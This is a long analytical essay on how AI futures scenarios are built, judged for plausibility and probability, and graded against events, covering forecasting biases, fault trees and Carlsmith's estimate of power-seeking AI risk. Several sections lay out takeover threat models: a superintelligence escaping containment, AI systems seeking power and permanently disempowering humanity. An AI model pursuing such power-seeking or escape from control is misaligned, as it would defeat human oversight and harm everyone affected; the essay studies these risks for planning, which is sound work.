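| Surprising | £191,000 to £385,000 | 1,800 to 26,900 |

For house prices, the surprising range was more than twice as wide as the plausible one. The plausible range was wider than the probable one by a small but statistically significant amount. For deaths, the plausible and probable ranges did not differ significantly. The word "surprising" therefore broadened people's thinking in both cases, while "plausible" broadened it a little for house prices and not measurably for deaths.

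The result for house prices is more reliable than the one for COVID-19 deaths. Among people who saw the simple diagram about COVID-19, the average surprising high figure was about 41,000 deaths, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was about 124,000. A few enormous guesses must have pulled the average up. The word also had no significant effect on the low figures for deaths, perhaps because a guess can't go below zero.

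Participants saw a difference in meaning between "plausible" and "probable". At the end, they rated how well 11 statements described the word they had been given. In the "plausible" group, ratings of statements about an understandable story, coherent causes and a lack of obstacles formed one cluster, while ratings of statements about strong evidence and high likelihood formed another. Many people can apparently tell a good story from a likely event when asked directly, but the difference largely disappears when they have to choose a number.

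The participants were members of the public working alone for about 20 minutes, whereas a real workshop brings informed people together for days. A group might broaden its members' thinking further, or talk them out of their more unusual ideas. The experiment also measured how wide the ranges were, not how often they contained the true figure, and wild guessing can widen a range too. The sensible way for an AI workshop to use the result is to ask for surprising outcomes first and then look for evidence, so that the search for evidence doesn't limit which futures the group considers.

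Planners can use plausibility to decide which futures to write about and then estimate how probable each one is, as long as they leave some probability for futures they did not think of.

### Coherence is the easy part

Wicke and colleagues tested how good ordinary people's scenarios are. In December 2015, they trained 40 students at a Turkish university to brainstorm, then asked them what might follow within six months if Turkey banned Syrian refugees from entering. The students wrote 135 scenarios in less than two hours. The researchers scored each one as high, medium or low on five criteria.

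| Criterion | What a high score required | Share with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | No contradictions | 98.5% |
| Order effects | The further effects of every outcome | 61.9% |
| Context | At least three contexts, such as politics, the economy and security | 60.0% |
| Completeness | Causes, outcomes, some assumptions and relevant background | 56.0% |
| Plausibility | Clear links between causes, outcomes and assumptions | 51.9% |

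Almost all the scenarios avoided contradictions, but only about half explained clearly how one event led to another. Coherence is easy to achieve in a short story because there is little room for contradiction. The plausibility score measures how clearly the events are linked, not the evidence for those links, so a student could have earned a high score for a clear explanation that was wrong.

Dhami, Wicke and Önkal (2022), in *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, repeated the task with a more structured technique that intelligence analysts use. Participants wrote three scenarios on average, which amounted to a baseline, best case and worst case. Again, the scenarios were significantly more likely to score high on coherence than on anything else. The type of scenario made no difference to its quality, but the scenarios people wrote first were more likely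 to score high on context and order effects than the later ones.

People may put their best ideas into the first scenario or get tired by the later ones, so a team that always starts with the future it expects will probably give the alternatives less thought. Different members could start with different scenarios, which would take almost no extra effort.

Coherent scenarios can still be wrong. The students' scenarios were nearly all coherent, and the first ones contained 176 predictions, although nobody had asked for any. Turkey adopted the policy a few weeks later, so Wicke and colleagues could check the predictions against news reports and other sources over the next six months. They found evidence that 44 percent had come true. The true share may be higher, because they counted a prediction as wrong if they found no report of the event.

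### What climate researchers check

Climate researchers have more data to test their scenarios against. The IAMC, a consortium of research teams that model energy, the economy and the climate together, first compares each scenario with recorded figures for 2025 and earlier. A scenario that doesn't match can no longer happen, often because it is years old and events turned out differently.

The IAMC also checks the speed of change. Nuclear plants, hydropower dams and carbon capture take a long time to build, so over the next five years the world is unlikely to install more than companies have announced. For solar and wind power, market forecasts provide upper and lower limits. For 2035 onward, the IAMC flags technologies that grow faster than people generally expect, which would be unusual but not strictly impossible. Another check flags scenarios that would damage other parts of the environment,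 which makes them undesirable but doesn't affect whether they could happen.

AI scenarios could undergo similar checks. The OECD's Progress Stalls, already partly outdated when it came out, would have failed the comparison with the past. The computing power in a story can also be compared with the data centres that companies have announced and the electricity available to run them. A check on growth would flag the million robots a month in the race ending of *AI 2027* and the year of 50 percent economic growth in Plan A. This would not refute either story, since both assume that AI does the work that now limits growth, but readers would know which claims need an explanation and could judge whether the scenario provides one.

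These checks cover only part of an AI scenario. Nobody has figures for how fast AI treaties are normally negotiated or how fast hidden goals normally appear in AI systems. Limits based on current forecasts also share the weakness of the word "plausible", because they would flag a real boom as readily as an impossible one.

Climate scenarios also show that a story backed by numbers can still be unsound. Kosow cites a study in which Schweizer and Kriegler reconstructed the assumptions behind storylines published by the United Nations' climate panel. Some storylines were much more consistent than others, and several fully consistent futures were missing from the set. Computer models had not fixed these problems, because a model can check only the parts of a story that it covers. A model of energy use, for instance, can't show that a government in the story has no reason to keep its promises.

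### A short AI scenario, line by line

Boaz Barak's "hot mess" scenario, in which small problems add up to a war, is easy to believe as a whole. The table divides it into steps. A supported step has some evidence, an assumed step could happen but needs a reason, and a missing link is an explanation the story needs but the steps do not provide.

| Step | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| People lose jobs, blame AI and turn against it | Supported | Many American voters in both parties already dislike AI, and the story works even if they blame it wrongly |
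| Companies build fewer data centres | Assumed | Companies could build in friendlier places |
| Companies reserve scarce computing power for their most profitable customers | Supported | Sellers usually favour whoever pays most |
| Inequality gets worse | Missing link | Somebody has to lose income or opportunities because they can't use the best AI |
| Terrorists use AI in a serious attack | Assumed | None of the earlier steps leads to it |
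| The American government withholds all new models from the public | Assumed | It could restrict only the most dangerous uses |
| China begins a secret programme | Assumed | China has a motive, but could also spy or propose a treaty |
| One country strikes first | Missing link | Its leaders must expect to survive nuclear retaliation |

On Wicke and colleagues' scale, the story would score high for coherence, because no step contradicts another, and high for context, because it covers the economy, politics and security. It would probably score medium for completeness, since the steps give causes and outcomes but not the assumptions behind them. Plausibility would also be medium, because only some links are clear. This is the same pattern as in the experiments. Barak offered the chain as an illustration, not a finished scenario, so these gaps are not flaws in his essay.

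Some gaps matter more than others. Without the step about inequality, the war would still happen. The attack matters more because it makes the government panic, and in the story it is just bad luck. A scenario can include bad luck, but a planner should notice that no policy on jobs or data centres would prevent this step. The first strike needs the most work. Barak discusses elsewhere why a country might attack while it has a temporary lead in AI and robotics, and a full scenario would have to establish that lead in the earlier steps.

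A check like the IAMC's would focus on the data centres. Companies take years to build them and the power stations they need, so many of the data centres that will be running in 2030 are already planned. For computing power to become scarce, the public would have to stop projects that are under way, or demand would have to grow faster than supply. If demand alone could cause the shortage, the backlash would not be necessary to the story.

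The verdicts in the table are judgements. Someone who has worked in counter-terrorism might say that the attack is the best-supported step. Even if every step were supported, the whole chain could still be improbable, because all of the steps would have to happen.

### Who decides what is plausible?

The choice of experts can change the verdict on a scenario, even when they all reason well. CLICCS's *Frequently asked questions*, from a climate research cluster at the University of Hamburg, describes an assessment of whether the world could almost eliminate carbon emissions by 2050. Other studies had concentrated on technical and practical requirements. The Hamburg researchers looked at social forces such as investment, consumption and journalism, and found evidence for only a partial reduction. An engineer can say the necessary technology is feasible while a sociologist says society is not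 changing fast enough to use it, and both may be right. The Hamburg researchers also identified changes that could make the larger reduction plausible.

If people judge a scenario's plausibility by their own experience, a researcher who has spent ten years watching AI models improve will tend to find rapid takeoff plausible, while a historian who has studied the slow spread of electricity will tend to find it implausible. Members of a panel drawn from only one of these groups would agree with each other, and an outsider might mistake that agreement for strong evidence.

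Keeler advises organisers to look beyond the "usual suspects" and to establish what stake each participant has in the subject. This advice is hard to apply to AI because employees of the leading companies know most about what the next models can do, but also gain if investors and governments believe in rapid progress. CFG excluded industry experts, which removed the conflict of interest but also some of the knowledge. It might be better to let them give evidence but not vote on which scenarios to keep.

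Crawford and Wright extend the question to non-experts. They evaluated 213 COVID-19 scenarios from the first six months of 2020 and found that most of the reported methods tended to be of low quality. By their standards, a good process includes the people events will affect, uses a method others could repeat, and revises the scenarios as news arrives. A good scenario also allows for powerful people acting in their own interest, which is part of what the AI Futures Project means by equilibrium. An economist can estimate how many people would lose their jobs in the British Transformation Economy scenario, but the workers may know better whether they would retrain, move or protest.

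Including more people creates a different difficulty, because their preferences can affect what they judge plausible. *Negotiating Plausibility* (Selin, 2014) describes NanoFutures, an American project on the social effects of nanotechnology. It aimed to develop plausible futures, find out which ones the public preferred and use those preferences to refine the futures. Preferences are worth collecting, but organisers should ask about them separately from plausibility, since people may call a future implausible because they dislike it or overlook a missing step because they hope for it.

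Most scenarios make claims in too many fields for one expert to judge. Pierre Wack's team at Shell assessed the oil reserves and the producers' motives separately, and a team writing about AI could divide its scenario the same way. For Barak's chain, labour economists would judge the job losses, power companies the data centres, and specialists in nuclear strategy the first strike. If the team published each panel's judgment with the names of those who agreed and disagreed, a reader who distrusted one panel could replace its answer and check whether the scenario was still plausible.

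## How probable is a detailed scenario?

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

or about 35 percent, although every step looked like a safe bet. Barak's path from job losses to war has eight steps, so at the same odds it would have a 43 percent chance. With even odds at each step, it would have a 0.4 percent chance. Every extra detail lowers the figure again. A committee like the one in *AI 2027* might well vote to keep using a dangerous system, but it is much less likely to do so by exactly 6 votes to 4.

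A type of outcome can be far more probable than any one story that leads to it. If there are five independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23,

or about 23 percent. A critic who shows that one takeover story is improbable has therefore shown little about takeover in general. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point by splitting the probability of an existential outcome in two. One part covers outcomes that come about through a specified worldwide catastrophe, and the other covers outcomes without one, such as gradual and permanent disempowerment. Anyone who estimates only the first part will get a total that is too low.

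Small risks also add up over time. Convergence Analysis calculates that a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe each year comes to about 63 percent over a century.

The 23 percent depends on the routes being independent. Suppose instead that all five are possible only if alignment turns out to be very hard, which has a 10 percent chance, and that each route then has a 50 percent chance. Each route still has a 5 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one happens falls to about 10 percent.

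### Why details make a story more convincing

People often judge a story to be more likely when it has more detail, though adding detail can't make it more likely. In 1983, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more probable, but the second group's average estimate was more than three times as high.

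The forecasters also answered a question about oil, and 245 Canadian students answered similar questions. The averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high guesses.

| Respondents | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Suspension of relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and suspension of relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and 30% fall in consumption: 0.36% |
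| Students | Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | Earthquake in California that causes such a flood: 3.1% |

Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is assuming its cause has happened. Relations might well break down after an invasion, and that higher probability raises people's estimate of both events happening, even though the invasion itself is unlikely.

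A more charitable explanation is that the forecasters who read about Poland learned of a danger the others had overlooked. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. If this explanation is right, the others' estimate was too low, and the estimate from those who read about Poland may have been reasonable. The smaller effect for oil fits this explanation, because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of a price rise. On this view, a good scenario helps people consider possibilities they would otherwise miss.

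That can't be the whole explanation, because people make the same mistake when they answer both questions themselves. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group of men is part of the first, but 65 percent of the students gave it a higher figure. When the researchers asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25 percent made the mistake. When students also had to estimate how many men were over 55, the share fell to 11 percent.

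The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many such biases disappear when questions use frequencies, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. A scenario team could apply this by asking its members to imagine 100 ways the next ten years might go, then say in how many the United States and China sign an AI treaty, and in how many of those the treaty lasts. This would make it harder to give a lasting treaty a higher figure than any treaty at all, but the 100 futures would still be imaginary, so the estimates could be consistent but still badly wrong.

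Writers as well as readers can overestimate how probable a detailed scenario is. AI Futures Project warns its readers about the simulation heuristic, the tendency to rate events as more likely when they are easier to imagine. Someone who has spent a year working out how one company loses control of one AI can picture that future far more clearly than any other. The heuristic would affect even a writer who avoided the conjunction fallacy by multiplying the probabilities of all the steps correctly, because each step would seem more likely than it did before the writing began.

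Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but that using them as the main way to judge probability could be highly misleading. Besides the conjunction fallacy, they saw a bias towards outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps. A careful plan succeeds in one way that is easy to narrate, but it can fail in many ways, each unlikely. A reader of *AI 2040* can follow Plan A from the treaty of 2029 to the handover of 2040. To judge how likely the plan is to succeed, the reader would also have to add up the probabilities of dozens of possible failures that nobody has written down.

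### When imagining more futures makes forecasts worse

Writing more scenarios can distort probability estimates, even though it means no single story has the advantage of being the only one anybody imagined. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied political experts' forecasts for almost 20 years, found this when he asked some of his experts to consider a range of scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the Japanese economy. According to Econlib (2006), their probabilities added up to about 100 percent before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent.

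In the Canadian exercise, the experts first considered simply whether the country would break up, then considered combinations of election results, referendums, economic downturns and levels of hostility. Each combination seemed at least somewhat probable to them, and they did not lower the probabilities of the others enough to compensate.

The effect was largest among the experts Tetlock called "foxes", who were usually the better forecasters. Foxes drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily than "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything. In this exercise the foxes' probabilities added up to 209 percent, as Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Even after they adjusted the figures to add up to 100 percent, their forecasts were only about as accurate as the hedgehogs'.

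Scaling probabilities to add up to 100 percent isn't enough to correct them, as a hypothetical case shows. A forecaster gives Canada a 20 percent chance of breaking up and an 80 percent chance of staying together. She then imagines five ways it could break up and gives each a 12 percent chance, without changing the 80 percent. Her total is now 140 percent. If she scales everything down to 100 percent, the chance of a break-up becomes 43 percent, more than double her original estimate, though she has learned nothing about Canada.

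Participants in an AI workshop could make the same mistake if they wrote six detailed takeover stories and one paragraph in which things go normally. To avoid it, they could first agree on the probability of a takeover and then divide that probability among the stories. If a story reveals a danger they had missed, they can raise the total, but they should say why.

Tetlock's result doesn't mean that scenario work always harms forecasts. In a later forecasting tournament, organisers trained participants in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development, for less than an hour a year. The scenario training included making sure that the probabilities of all the options added up to 100 percent. Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that there is limited evidence that training people to overcome their biases improves their decisions, and calls this programme a rare exception. The experts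 in the Canadian exercise had imagined more futures without being told from the start to keep their estimates consistent in this way.

### Fault trees

Engineers use fault trees to combine many routes to disaster more systematically. A fault tree starts with the disaster at the top and works down through the events that could cause it. An AND gate means every event below it has to happen, and an OR gate means one is enough. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study to use such methods to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex system, the nuclear reactor.

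Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a superintelligence that seizes control from humanity and causes a global catastrophe. Six conditions have to hold together:

- It is possible for an AI to improve itself until it is superintelligent.
- Somebody builds an AI that can start this process.
- Efforts to contain the AI fail.
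- Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on its unsafe goals.

An AND gate joins the six conditions, so preventing any one of them prevents this catastrophe. OR gates further down join alternatives. For example, the first self-improving AI could have a new design or copy a human brain. Copying a brain has its own AND gate, because somebody would have to scan the brain, turn the scan into a digital model and run it.

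Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, because they consider many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They don't even know whether some gates in the tree should be AND or OR, so they mark these "AND/OR?". One such gate covers four kinds of safety measure that developers could build in before the AI improves itself: safe goals, goals that stay the same, openness to correction, and anything else that might work. If any one of these measures is enough, the danger remains only if all four fail, but if all four are necessary, it remains if any one fails.

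The choice of gate can matter more than the probabilities. If each of the four measures has a 30 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all four fail (an AND gate) is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent. The chance that at least one fails (an OR gate) is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent. Experts who agree on the probability of each failure could therefore reach overall estimates that differ by a factor of nearly a hundred if they choose different gates.

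The tree covers only scenarios in which an AI improves itself and gains a decisive advantage. It leaves out coups, wars and gradual disempowerment, so even with a complete set of numbers, its total would not be the probability of an AI catastrophe.

### Carlsmith's six premises

A simpler model is a single chain of premises. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) assigns probabilities to the premises of an argument that misaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans.

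Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column multiplies the probabilities so far.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
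| 4. Some of them seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 percent. The third and fifth premises, at 40 percent each, reduce it most. He was unsure about the third partly because he expected testing to reveal many dangerous systems before anyone used them. The fifth requires the damage to grow far beyond $1 trillion, which is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and people might respond in time.

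Carlsmith considers the sixth premise nearly certain, but Barrett and Baum assume that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. Any comparison of their models would have to account for this difference in definition.

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent, without new figures for each premise. The arithmetic rules out one simple explanation. If he had become certain of the first two premises and left the others alone, the product would have been

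0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099,

which is still just under 10 percent. He must therefore have become more worried about at least one of the later premises, or about catastrophes outside the argument. The same sum is useful to readers who think that such systems already exist and that companies plainly want to build them. If they accept Carlsmith's original figures for the rest, their estimate should be about 10 percent, not 5.

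Small changes to the premises' probabilities have a large effect on the result. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives 12 percent, and lowering each by ten gives just under 2 percent. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates gave results from about 1 to 40 percent. He also reports that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations came to mind. The model is more useful for locating disagreements than for estimating the risk. Two people who put the risk at 1 percent and 30 percent can compare their probabilities for each premise and may find that they differ mainly about the third.

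Carlsmith has two broader doubts about his estimate. The argument as a whole seems to him "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong. Also, most people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it, which may push his estimate up.

### Do more stages make the answer too low?

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that such arguments can commit what he calls the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". A writer can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. People hesitate to give any stage a probability near 100 percent, so each extra stage lowers the product. Someone who never goes above 90 percent would give an event that is sure to happen at most about a 35 percent chance if it were divided into ten stages, and 12 percent if it were divided into twenty.

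People may also fail to imagine properly that the earlier stages have happened. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that a disaster requires three failures. If alignment is hard, each failure has an 80 percent chance. If it is easy, each has a 20 percent chance. Judged separately, each failure has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 percent. But the first failure would be evidence that alignment is hard, so the second should get 68 percent and the third about 76 percent. The correct answer is

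0.5 × 0.68 × 0.76 ≈ 0.26,

or about 26 percent, twice as high. Carlsmith's premises have this structure, since whatever makes safe systems hard to build would also make a trillion-dollar failure more likely. His probabilities are meant to take the earlier premises into account, but nobody can be sure of having done this fully.

A third complaint is that the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. Someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that lacks one of the three properties might still seek power. Carlsmith accepts this and treats the product as a lower bound. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that doesn't fit his premises. He leaves out other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

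His main reply is that using fewer stages can hide how much has to go wrong. "AI takes over" sounds like one event, but it includes building the system, failing to notice its goals and failing to stop it. Some outcomes do require many things to happen, and a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments support him, because their forecasters overestimated the probability of a combination of events that they judged as a whole.

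Carlsmith also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again comes to about 5 percent. A positive version, which asks how likely people are to avoid the catastrophe, gives about 95 percent. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because he deliberately tried to make his figures consistent and had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A better test would give the long version to one group and the short version to another, as Tversky and Kahneman did with the invasion of Poland. If the long version reliably produced lower estimates, researchers would know roughly how large the bias was, but not which estimate was closer to the truth.

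Until somebody does this, it is sensible to estimate the conclusion directly as well as through its premises, and to look for the reason if the two estimates differ. A vivid story may have influenced the direct estimate, or the premises may include a stage that should be treated as nearly certain.

### From a chain to a network

A chain is a poor way to show one uncertainty that affects several others. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk as a network. It builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, and its software accepts probability estimates. An arrow from one hypothesis to another means that learning about the first should change one's estimate of the second. For example, evidence that AI systems can design their own successors might raise the probability of a fast takeoff. The speed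 of takeoff affects whether people could correct a mistake in time.

The main part of the network has 26 parameters, and each has a smaller model behind it. A researcher can change one assumption and follow its effects through the rest, which is difficult with a story. But Convergence Analysis calls the approach fragile because so much has to be right before the result means anything. It also doubts that a diagram can capture such complex and unprecedented events. Meyer, who worked on a later project to automate this kind of modelling, describes the original work as "arduously manual".

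More detailed networks also need more judgements. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop with 22 experts and point out that five quantities have 10 possible pairwise correlations, while ten have 45. Most current models of AI risk treat the quantities as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. A yes-or-no event that depends on three others needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of their outcomes. If it depends on ten others, it needs 1,024, which is more than any panel of experts could estimate with care.

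Standard networks of this type, known as Bayesian networks, can't contain loops either. In many AI scenarios, a race leads to an accident, the accident frightens governments, and their response slows the race. Carlsmith expects such corrections and allows for them when he estimates his later premises. A modeller using a Bayesian network would have to include a separate race, accident and response for each year, which multiplies the number of judgements again.

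Nuclear engineers can check some of their estimates against the records of pumps and valves. AI researchers have test results, incident reports and expert opinion, but Jackson and colleagues find problems with all three. Tests show whether a system has an ability, but not how often anyone will misuse it. Incident reports often don't record what part AI played. Experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to calibrate them. A network can therefore combine beliefs correctly and show which matter most without making them more accurate.

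### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

Neither the British Government Office for Science nor CFG gives likelihoods for its scenarios. CFG considered including them but decided to focus on helping policymakers understand each possible future and the decisions that could lead to it. The British scenarios leave out any new government policy, so a probability for one of them would apply only if the government introduced no new policy until 2030. The office has called that implausible.

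CFG's own method provides another reason for leaving out probabilities. Suppose that someone could predict each of its nine yes-or-no statements with 80 percent confidence, and that the statements were independent. Even the most likely combination would then have only a

0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13,

or 13 percent, chance. Most of the others would have far less than 1 percent, and the stories add many further details. A number attached to a full story would be tiny, and a minister might take it as a reason to ignore the whole category of outcomes. If the number applied to the category instead, CFG would have to say exactly which futures belonged to it.

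Experts' forecasts may not deserve much trust either. Convergence Analysis cites an assessment of a 2019 forecasting tournament on AI progress in which the predictions only narrowly beat chance. The dates experts give for AGI also change greatly with the wording of the question. In a study that Convergence Analysis describes, Kilian and colleagues listed 14 uncertainties with 47 possible values in total, giving more than 15 million combinations. They asked experts to forecast each uncertainty and used a computer to reduce the combinations to four scenarios. Convergence Analysis warns that these scenarios are only as accurate as the experts' forecasts.

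These are good reasons not to put a percentage on each story, but if no likelihoods are given at all, readers may assume that every scenario is equally likely. CFG has ten endings, so a reader might give "Loss of Control" a 10 percent chance. CFG's method doesn't support that figure, because the team chose its futures partly for their relevance to policy and merged many others.

Planners also need at least a rough idea of likelihood when a measure helps in only some futures. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would prevent £20 billion of damage in Take-Off, but is useless in the other British scenarios. It is worth buying if futures like Take-Off have more than a 5 percent chance. A department could decide without an exact probability if its experts' estimates ranged from 10 to 40 percent, because all of them would be above that threshold. If the estimates ranged from 1 to 40 percent,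 as Carlsmith's did when he varied his premises, the department would have to find out why the experts disagreed or look for a cheaper safeguard.

Regulators have a stronger need for numbers. California requires developers of the most advanced models to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Jackson and colleagues argue that scenarios without numbers are not enough to set defensible limits on such risks or compare the effects of different safeguards. Some of them developed the two quantitative methods that the paper compares, so they have an interest in the answer. But it is hard to see how a regulator could enforce a limit on risk without estimating it.

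Scenario teams can meet much of this need without assigning a probability to any full story. They can estimate the chance of a broad outcome, such as AI surpassing experts by 2030, and of the main branches that follow. The outcomes should not overlap, and teams should leave some probability for futures that fit none of them. *AI 2040* comes close to this. It keeps percentages out of the story and separately estimates how likely each plan is and how well it would turn out.

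## How well have earlier AI scenarios matched events?

Several AI scenarios are now old enough to compare with events. Anyone grading them first has to decide what counts as a match, because a writer can get an event's date right but its cause wrong, or predict the right events in the right order but a year too early.

### Ways to score a scenario

The most direct way to grade a scenario is to treat each dated claim as a prediction and mark it right, partly right or wrong. This suits a story with many specific claims. But correct easy claims raise the score as much as correct hard ones, so a good grader also records how hard each claim was to predict when the writer made it.

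Another method measures the pace of events. If something takes 12 months in the scenario and 18 months in reality, events are moving at two-thirds of the predicted speed. Nearly every date in the scenario may then be wrong, but a reader can still use it by making the remaining intervals 1.5 times as long. This works only if the pace stays the same.

A grader can also check whether events happened for the reasons the writer gave. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson each built models of AI progress that were close on company spending and computing power per dollar, so they more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But Scott Alexander found in a retrospective, which a reader quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that the models had badly underestimated progress in algorithms, which improved by about 200 percent a year instead of 30. Over five years, that is the difference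 between a 243-fold gain and a less than fourfold one. A grader who checked only the spending forecasts would have trusted the models far too much.

These methods don't suit a set of contrasting futures, since nobody claimed that any one of them would happen. A grader can instead check whether events stayed within the range the set covered. The set fails if events go beyond its extremes or combine in an important way that it left out. A very broad set passes this test easily but gives planners little information.

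### A story from 2021

The best-known test case is Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021), an imagined history of each year from 2022 to 2026. He wrote it for a workshop more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and expected the real world to diverge from it quickly.

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader graded 35 claims about the scenario's first three years, marking 19 as right, 9 as partly right or ambiguous and 7 as wrong. (These totals come from the yearly counts, which the post adds up incorrectly.) Accuracy was lower for later years, falling from 7 right out of 9 for 2022 to 5 out of 10 for 2023 and 7 out of 16 for 2024.

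Kokotajlo later went through the whole story himself with the journalist Clara Collier. The table draws on both assessments, and on dates from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

| Claim in the story | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 2022: people pay for chatbots that are fun but erratic | Right |
| 2023: hype soars, and revenue can repay training costs within about a year | Right |
| 2024: the United States and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right event, but the controls came in late 2022 |
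| 2024: new factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong |
| 2024: hype fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | Wrong |
| 2024–26: AI propaganda helps split the internet into political territories | Mostly wrong |
| 2025: companies let models work for longer instead of making them bigger | Right |
| 2025: AI matches human experts at the board game Diplomacy | Happened in 2022, with a caveat |
| 2026: AI assistants finally do useful work | Right |
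| 2026: hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | Too low |
| 2026: assistants play video games with their users | Wrong |
| 2026: chatbots talk at length about their feelings | Partly right |

Kokotajlo's story did best on how AI systems would develop. He described models that write "notes to self" before answering, which researchers now call chain of thought. He also described "bureaucracies" of models that call on one another and check one another's work, much as teams of AI agents do now. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he says he kept asking what the obvious next step would be and was rather lucky to get the exact years right.

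Kokotajlo was right about the agents and when they would arrive, but partly wrong about how companies would build them. In the story, companies combine language models with game-playing AI and train the result on Diplomacy, a game of negotiation and betrayal. A Diplomacy-playing system called Cicero appeared three years earlier than in the story, but it matched people only when they didn't know they were playing against an AI. Companies later built their agents by training models on coding, mathematics and web research. He says a quick calculation would have shown him that video games were expensive for models to process and would bring in little money.

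The story got several things wrong about 2024. The outside reader found that seven new chip factories had opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. The predicted slowdown in chatbot use did not happen either. The Government Office for Science reports that ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, to about 800 million. The story also mentioned "Harris' election" in passing, but Donald Trump won in 2024.

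The propaganda forecast is harder to grade. In the story, political campaigns and technology companies use AI to steer opinion, and by 2026 the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia each have their own part of the internet. Kokotajlo told Collier that he basically got this wrong. He thinks he extended a 2021 trend of many technology companies openly leaning left, which soon reversed. But he is still very unsure how much effect AI propaganda has, because people who run bot farms don't publish their results.

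Vague wording also makes predictions hard to score. Kokotajlo wrote that nobody would train anything "substantially bigger" in 2024. The outside reader put this among the most impressive predictions, while Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models. Both verdicts are defensible, since the story gives no threshold for "substantially".

The outside grading was not entirely independent either. The reader spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was then working on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. A fair summary is that Kokotajlo got just over half of the claims for 2022 to 2024 right, and did much better on technology than on society. Scott Alexander, another *AI 2027* writer, was more generous in Astral Codex Ten, where he wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before adding several exceptions.

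### *AI 2027* after its first year

Kokotajlo's second scenario contains more numbers, which makes its pace easier to measure. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They judged most of the other predictions to be on pace. In July they raised the figure to about 75 percent, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data.

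Accuracy varied widely around this average. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, were predicted to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. They rose only to 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

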